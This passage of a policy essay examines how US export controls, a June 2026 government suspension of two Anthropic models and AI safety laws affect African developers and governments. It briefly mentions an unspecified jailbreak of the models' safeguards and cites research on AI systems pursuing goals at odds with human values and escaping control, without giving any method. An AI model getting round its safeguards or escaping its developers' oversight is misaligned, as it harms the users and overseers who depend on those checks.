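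The Diffusion Rule illustrates Philip Thigo's point, made about technology in general, that access alone is not power. A middle-tier country could have received every chip it could afford and still had no say over its tier, its cap or the conditions for raising it. The US government later conceded much of this complaint when it objected to "second-tier status".

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce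 Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It still complied, switching off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models stayed online.

The government's June order restricted the use of models, which went further than the Diffusion Rule's control on the transfer of weights would have gone. For years, the Bureau had held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they could not download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)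 calls the restriction on use an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

In June, developers in Kigali and Chicago lost access at the same time, which gave Americans a reason to object too. If AI companies build reliable nationality checks, a future order could cut off African developers without affecting Americans.

Access came back in stages. In late June the US government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to some users, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's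 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Within a day, *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (Mohamet, 2026), an article on the Senegalese news site Senego, called the suspension perhaps one of the clearest signals of the era and one that Africa could no longer ignore. Mohamet wrote that access to the most strategic AI could now depend on nationality. The order did restrict access by nationality, though in practice Anthropic had shut out Americans as well.

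Mohamet's article is an opinion piece, not a statement by Senegal's government. It is unclear whether any African government protested formally. The Peace and Security Council's call for AI sovereignty and the Nairobi summit's promise to support open-weight AI both came before June, so neither was a reaction to the order. Solly Malatsi's defence of South African neutrality came afterwards, in August, but is only weak evidence of an official response.

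### Chip limits and model cut-offs

Limits on chip sales take effect slowly because they apply to new purchases, and data centres can keep running the machines they already have. They mainly hurt people who want to train models or run them at scale. A model cut-off takes effect within hours and affects anyone who has built a product on that model, including people who have never bought a GPU. A hospital whose triage software uses a closed model could lose the service overnight, but it could recover just as quickly if another model does the job well enough.

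The usual remedies therefore do different work:

| What becomes unavailable | Local data centre | Open-weight models | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US chips | Existing chips run until they wear out | Smaller models make existing chips go further | Chinese chips are an alternative, with legal risk |
| A foreign cloud service | Can replace it, if large enough | Users can move the model to another server | Another cloud can take over |
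| A closed US model | No help without another model to run | A fallback, usually a less capable one | Helps most if one supplier is outside US control |

A national data centre full of GPUs would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic held the weights. A good open-weight model, installed in advance, could have kept many services running in that data centre or, for much less money, on a rented server in another country. Governments would get more protection against model cut-offs per dollar by testing a fallback model in advance than by buying hardware.

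Using several suppliers helps less if they are all subject to the same government. A company that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI in June would have moved to a supplier that was also under pressure from the US government. Huawei is the main alternative to US chip suppliers, but when the Bureau withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance the same day on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. An African bank with American partners would have to take that warning seriously.

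### The November 2026 controls

On 16 November 2026, the US addressed Chinese access again in a rule that also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. None of the five is African. US-headquartered companies are exempt if exporters meet reporting conditions, so American cloud companies in Malaysia again have an advantage over local ones.

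The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. If an African country became a route for smuggled GPUs, all its buyers could therefore need licences, including universities that had done nothing wrong. Better customs checks on GPU shipments would be a cheap precaution.

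Another part of the rule already applies in Africa. Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. Before this rule, US controls did not generally cover renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the government wants to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

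Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million on the US performance scale, counted across linked sites. That is roughly 760 H100s. Few companies in Kinshasa or Khartoum are likely to rent that many, so the rule should not affect most customers in embargoed African states. It matters more to data-centre operators in Kenya or South Africa who hope to attract large Chinese customers. A long contract with a Chinese technology company could keep an African cluster in use and pay for capacity that local startups also use. Above the threshold, the operator would now need a licence, although the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

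African governments and companies can send the Bureau comments until 19 January 2027. They could ask for a clear way to show that Chinese firms are not using a shared regional cluster to get around the export controls.

The rule could also affect African developers indirectly. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Many African developers build on Chinese open-weight models, which may improve more slowly if Chinese companies have less compute.

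Chinese authorities have reportedly held consultations on limiting exports of their country's AI models too, but these may not lead to a rule. A limit on closed models alone would have little effect on developers who run downloaded weights on their own servers. If companies had to stop publishing weights, existing copies of models such as Alibaba's Qwen would still work, but African developers would not get later improvements. They could switch to other models, as Sunflower's developers have shown, but each switch would require new training and testing. Switching to Google's Gemma would also mean relying on an American company to keep publishing weights.

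## Whether safety restrictions are fair to African countries

The reasons for a foreign restriction matter when judging its fairness, even though a developer in Nairobi who loses access to a model suffers the same loss whatever the reason. A government may impose export controls to keep a military or commercial lead, and it can sort buyers by country, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Safety rules instead bind the company that builds the model. For example, a law might require the company to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, regardless of where its customers live.

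Companies also set their own limits on who may use a model and for what. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes how, during Ghana's 2024 presidential election, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its social media posts. The ban may well have protected Ghanaian voters, but an American company made the decision under its own rules.

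Some restrictions are hard to classify. In June 2026 the US government used export law to suspend two Anthropic models, apparently because of a weakness in their safeguards. An African developer could agree that the weakness needed fixing and still object to an order that singled out foreigners.

### The charge of discrimination

The complaint that foreign restrictions discriminate against Africa combines four claims: the danger comes from a few rich countries and companies, the limits also fall on others, those others had no say in them, and they get nothing in return. African researchers and officials have made versions of each claim, but usually separately.

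Africans have little part in building the most capable AI systems. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, put Africa's share of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models below 0.5%. CIPESA (2026), a digital rights organisation based in Kampala, published a joint civil society statement that criticises "a handful of US and Chinese" multinationals. But some of the people who misuse AI are in Africa. Segun and colleagues report that Ghanaian fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams.

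The Senegalese writer Mohamet made the second claim after the June suspension, when he warned that access could now depend on nationality. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (2026), Chinasa Okolo warns of a less direct burden. Many African governments have signed non-binding declarations on AI safety, which Okolo says could pressure them to build their policies around the priorities of Western companies and funders. The second claim is plainly true of export controls, but whether it is true of safety laws depends on how much those laws burden Africans in practice.

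The African Union itself complains about Africa's lack of a say. Section 2.4.6.3 of its Continental Strategy notes that rich countries host most forums on AI and that Africa has little presence in them. It also cites travel costs, poor information about events and a shortage of technical expertise, some of which African governments could fix themselves. Some African countries have taken part, however. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

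Like Germans and Brazilians, Africans had no vote on New York's or California's AI laws, but most African states have a weaker bargaining position. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, points out that European legislation affects foreign companies because they want access to the European market. Few African countries have comparable leverage on their own, which is a good reason for them to negotiate together.

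Africa has received something in return, though not reliably. Britain, Canada, the United States and other partners pledged £80 million at Bletchley for AI development, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. The goals included expanding computing capacity and helping at least ten countries draft AI laws. Okolo reports few updates since, and suggests that Britain's 2024 change of government is the likely reason. According to Iluobe and Selvan's reference list, British and Canadian development funds did pay for the paper by Segun and colleagues, apparently under the same programme.

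All four claims are closest to true for export controls. They are much weaker against a law that requires a company to test its model before selling it to anyone, because African customers also get the safer model.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restrictions can also point to Africa's vulnerability to cyberattacks. A criminal can use a model in one country to attack a bank in another, and capable models make such attacks easier. States with poor defences are likely to lose the most. If so, Africans have more to gain than most people from limits on dangerous capabilities, even though they build few of the models.

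Segun and colleagues supply much of the evidence. They warn that AI programming tools can find flaws in government websites that already have weak security, and that many states struggle to enforce their data protection laws. They also cite about 840 million cyber threats recorded in Kenya in the last three months of 2024. This figure suggests heavy exposure, but it is a poor measure of losses because such counts usually include automated scans that do no damage. It also does not show how many of the threats involved AI.

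The argument supports limits on what anyone can do with a model, but not the exclusion of Africans in particular. Restricting access by nationality could even make African countries less safe. Suppose a developer gives only selected American companies access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix their products first. A bank in Lagos would benefit from fixes to the commercial software it buys, but it couldn't use the model to find flaws in the payment system it wrote itself. Adding African banks and national incident response teams to the list of trusted users would address this without opening the model to everyone.

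Open-weight models pose a harder problem. Segun and colleagues worry that groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab could use open-source AI to produce propaganda and hide their identities. They cite an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist actors, though this figure does not measure how many people the content influenced. Developers cannot recall weights after publishing them, so open-weight models protect African users from a foreign cut-off. A government that wants this protection must either accept that criminals get it too or support limits on publishing the most dangerous models.

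### What the African Union has already accepted

Section 2.4.4.2 of the Continental Strategy treats AI safety as an African concern. It lists cyber-attacks, fraud, illegal surveillance, disinformation, and physical risks from AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. It also warns that a military system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading one side to raise its guard and then the other to do the same.

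The section recommends "the highest standard of AI safety and security across the Continent", an expert group on peace and security, an annual conference and a centre of excellence on AI safety. Its list of threats cites a British government paper on generative AI, which fits Okolo's concern about foreign influence on African priorities. African governments nevertheless face every threat on the list.

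Section 2.4.6.3 goes further and asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". That endorsement makes it hard for the AU to dismiss catastrophic risk as a foreign concern. However, the actions listed are coordination, training for diplomats and preparation for meetings. None of them deals specifically with such risks or commits the AU to supporting any particular limit on models.

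The institutions have been slow to follow. The Peace and Security Council set up a five-member advisory group on AI in June 2024, with one member for each AU region. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* gives the group's term as 2024 to 2028. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa.

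### Whether safety laws hold back African developers

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to developers above the same revenue threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

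Several African companies, including the South African telecoms group MTN, earn more than $500 million a year, but none appears to have trained a model near the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 working at about 40% of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 70 million GPU-hours. That is ten times Tsado and Miller's estimate of Africa's unmet demand for training over three years. If all 12,000 of Cassava's GPUs matched the H100 and did nothing else, they would take about eight months to reach it.

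A startup that adapts an open-weight model for Luganda or Hausa is far below these limits. Even if it adapted a very large model, its revenue would be too low for the heaviest duties to apply. The two state laws therefore place almost no direct burden on African developers.

European law could affect more African companies. The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on how people use a system as well as on how large a model is. A small Kenyan company that sells recruitment software in Germany will have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems once they apply. Complying will cost the company money, although its European competitors will face the same requirements and it can avoid them by selling only elsewhere.

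African safety rules are not much of a burden either, because there are few of them. Segun and colleagues cite an index of 41 African countries in which only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, including work by non-state groups. A shortage of money is a much more likely constraint. Okolo reports that African AI startups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of the world's venture capital for AI companies.

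### Delay, price and refusal of service

Safety laws could still hurt African developers through the companies they buy from. Testing may delay a release, although neither New York nor California makes a company wait for government approval. A delay would put Africans at a disadvantage if the company launched at home months before it launched abroad, but not if everyone waited equally long. African security teams would suffer most if attackers obtained the model before they did.

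The effect on prices is probably small. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue that spent $5 million a year on compliance could recover the money by raising its prices by 1%. A larger company could recover the same amount with a smaller increase. For a Nigerian customer who pays in dollars, a modest fall in the naira could raise the price by more than 1%.

Refusal of service is a more serious concern. A company that fears liability may ask customers to prove their identity or institutional affiliation before it unlocks sensitive abilities, such as advanced help with cybersecurity. An independent researcher in Kampala may find this proof harder to provide than an employee of a large American firm would. The company might then turn the researcher away even though no law requires it to.

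Nobody seems to have counted such refusals, and they would be hard to separate from decisions based on sanctions, payment problems or low expected sales. African governments could ask companies to publish refusal rates by country, with reasons, and to accept verification by African universities or regulators. This would reveal more about discrimination than another general declaration on access.

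### What African states ask for in negotiations

At its ministerial session on 16 April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council affirmed Africa's "sovereign right to harness artificial intelligence". It called for inclusive global rules, meaningful human control and fair sharing of benefits. The ministers also expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation and the use of AI as a weapon, and they did not ask for an exemption from safety rules.

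Two of the Council's requests may conflict. It wants companies to disclose source code so that Africa can catch up, and it wants less misuse of AI. Source code alone is not enough to run a large model, but if developers also disclosed the weights, they could not block criminals from using the model. The communiqué does not specify which code companies should disclose. Negotiators could ask for wide disclosure of ordinary government software while accepting secure, supervised access to the most dangerous models.

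Dersso and Habu, in *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), see the session as the start of a more realistic approach after the Council's enthusiastic first meeting on AI in 2024. They call for more attention to autonomous weapons, job losses, surveillance and the energy and water that data centres use. Algeria's minister for startups, Noureddine Ouadah, used the session to call for a continental framework for AI governance (APS, *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework*, 2026). The Common African Position was still unfinished less than three months before governments met in Geneva.

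The Geneva meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue can influence the international agenda but cannot make binding decisions, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, which includes most African states.

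The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also objected to a handful of large economies deciding the rules, and warned of dependence on foreign systems trained on developing countries' own data. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for both wider access and priority for safety, especially children's safety, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

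African representation is growing in some international AI bodies. Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, reports that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, will co-chair the commission. But Spiniello argues that many countries can formally participate while a few powers keep control of the infrastructure and the agenda.

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, through which governments cooperate on testing advanced models. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented it at the network's launch in 2024. Segun and colleagues note that African groups lack the computing power to run complex automated tests on frontier models. They propose an African AI Safety Institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. The language tests would help the network, since a safeguard that works in English may fail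 in Amharic.

### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Some critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already harming. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of AI safety research, reports no attempts in that literature to address anti-Blackness and racial harm. The paper is about Black people in general, not African states. Its finding is evidence of neglect, but does not show that work on catastrophic risk caused it.

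*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), by Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke in Africa Is a Country, stresses existing harms such as surveillance and exclusion, and warns against seeing Africa only as a place that needs protection. Timcke also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, so concern about present harms is compatible with support for an African safety institute.

Other African researchers take the more extreme dangers seriously. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan call it a "well-grounded concern" that highly capable AI could pursue goals at odds with human values and cause damage on a global scale, and they examine what Global South countries can do about it. Segun and colleagues also list loss of control as a risk, but their examples are mostly of armed groups seizing military AI, not of an AI system escaping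 its developers' control.

Governments have concentrated on more immediate problems. Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 speeches and statements along with 13 national strategies or frameworks, and rated attention to safety as low in six of the 13. They quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". They argue that longer-term risks get almost no attention. This criticism seems too harsh, because they count technological dependence among those risks, and the AU's demands for sovereignty are largely about dependence.

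Iluobe and Selvan also call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". Their evidence covers what governments write and say, so it cannot show how safety rules affect companies. The trade-off may be real for a small ministry, because the few specialists who could test a frontier model are often the ones it needs to investigate a biased loan system. Regional testing teams would let several governments share those specialists.
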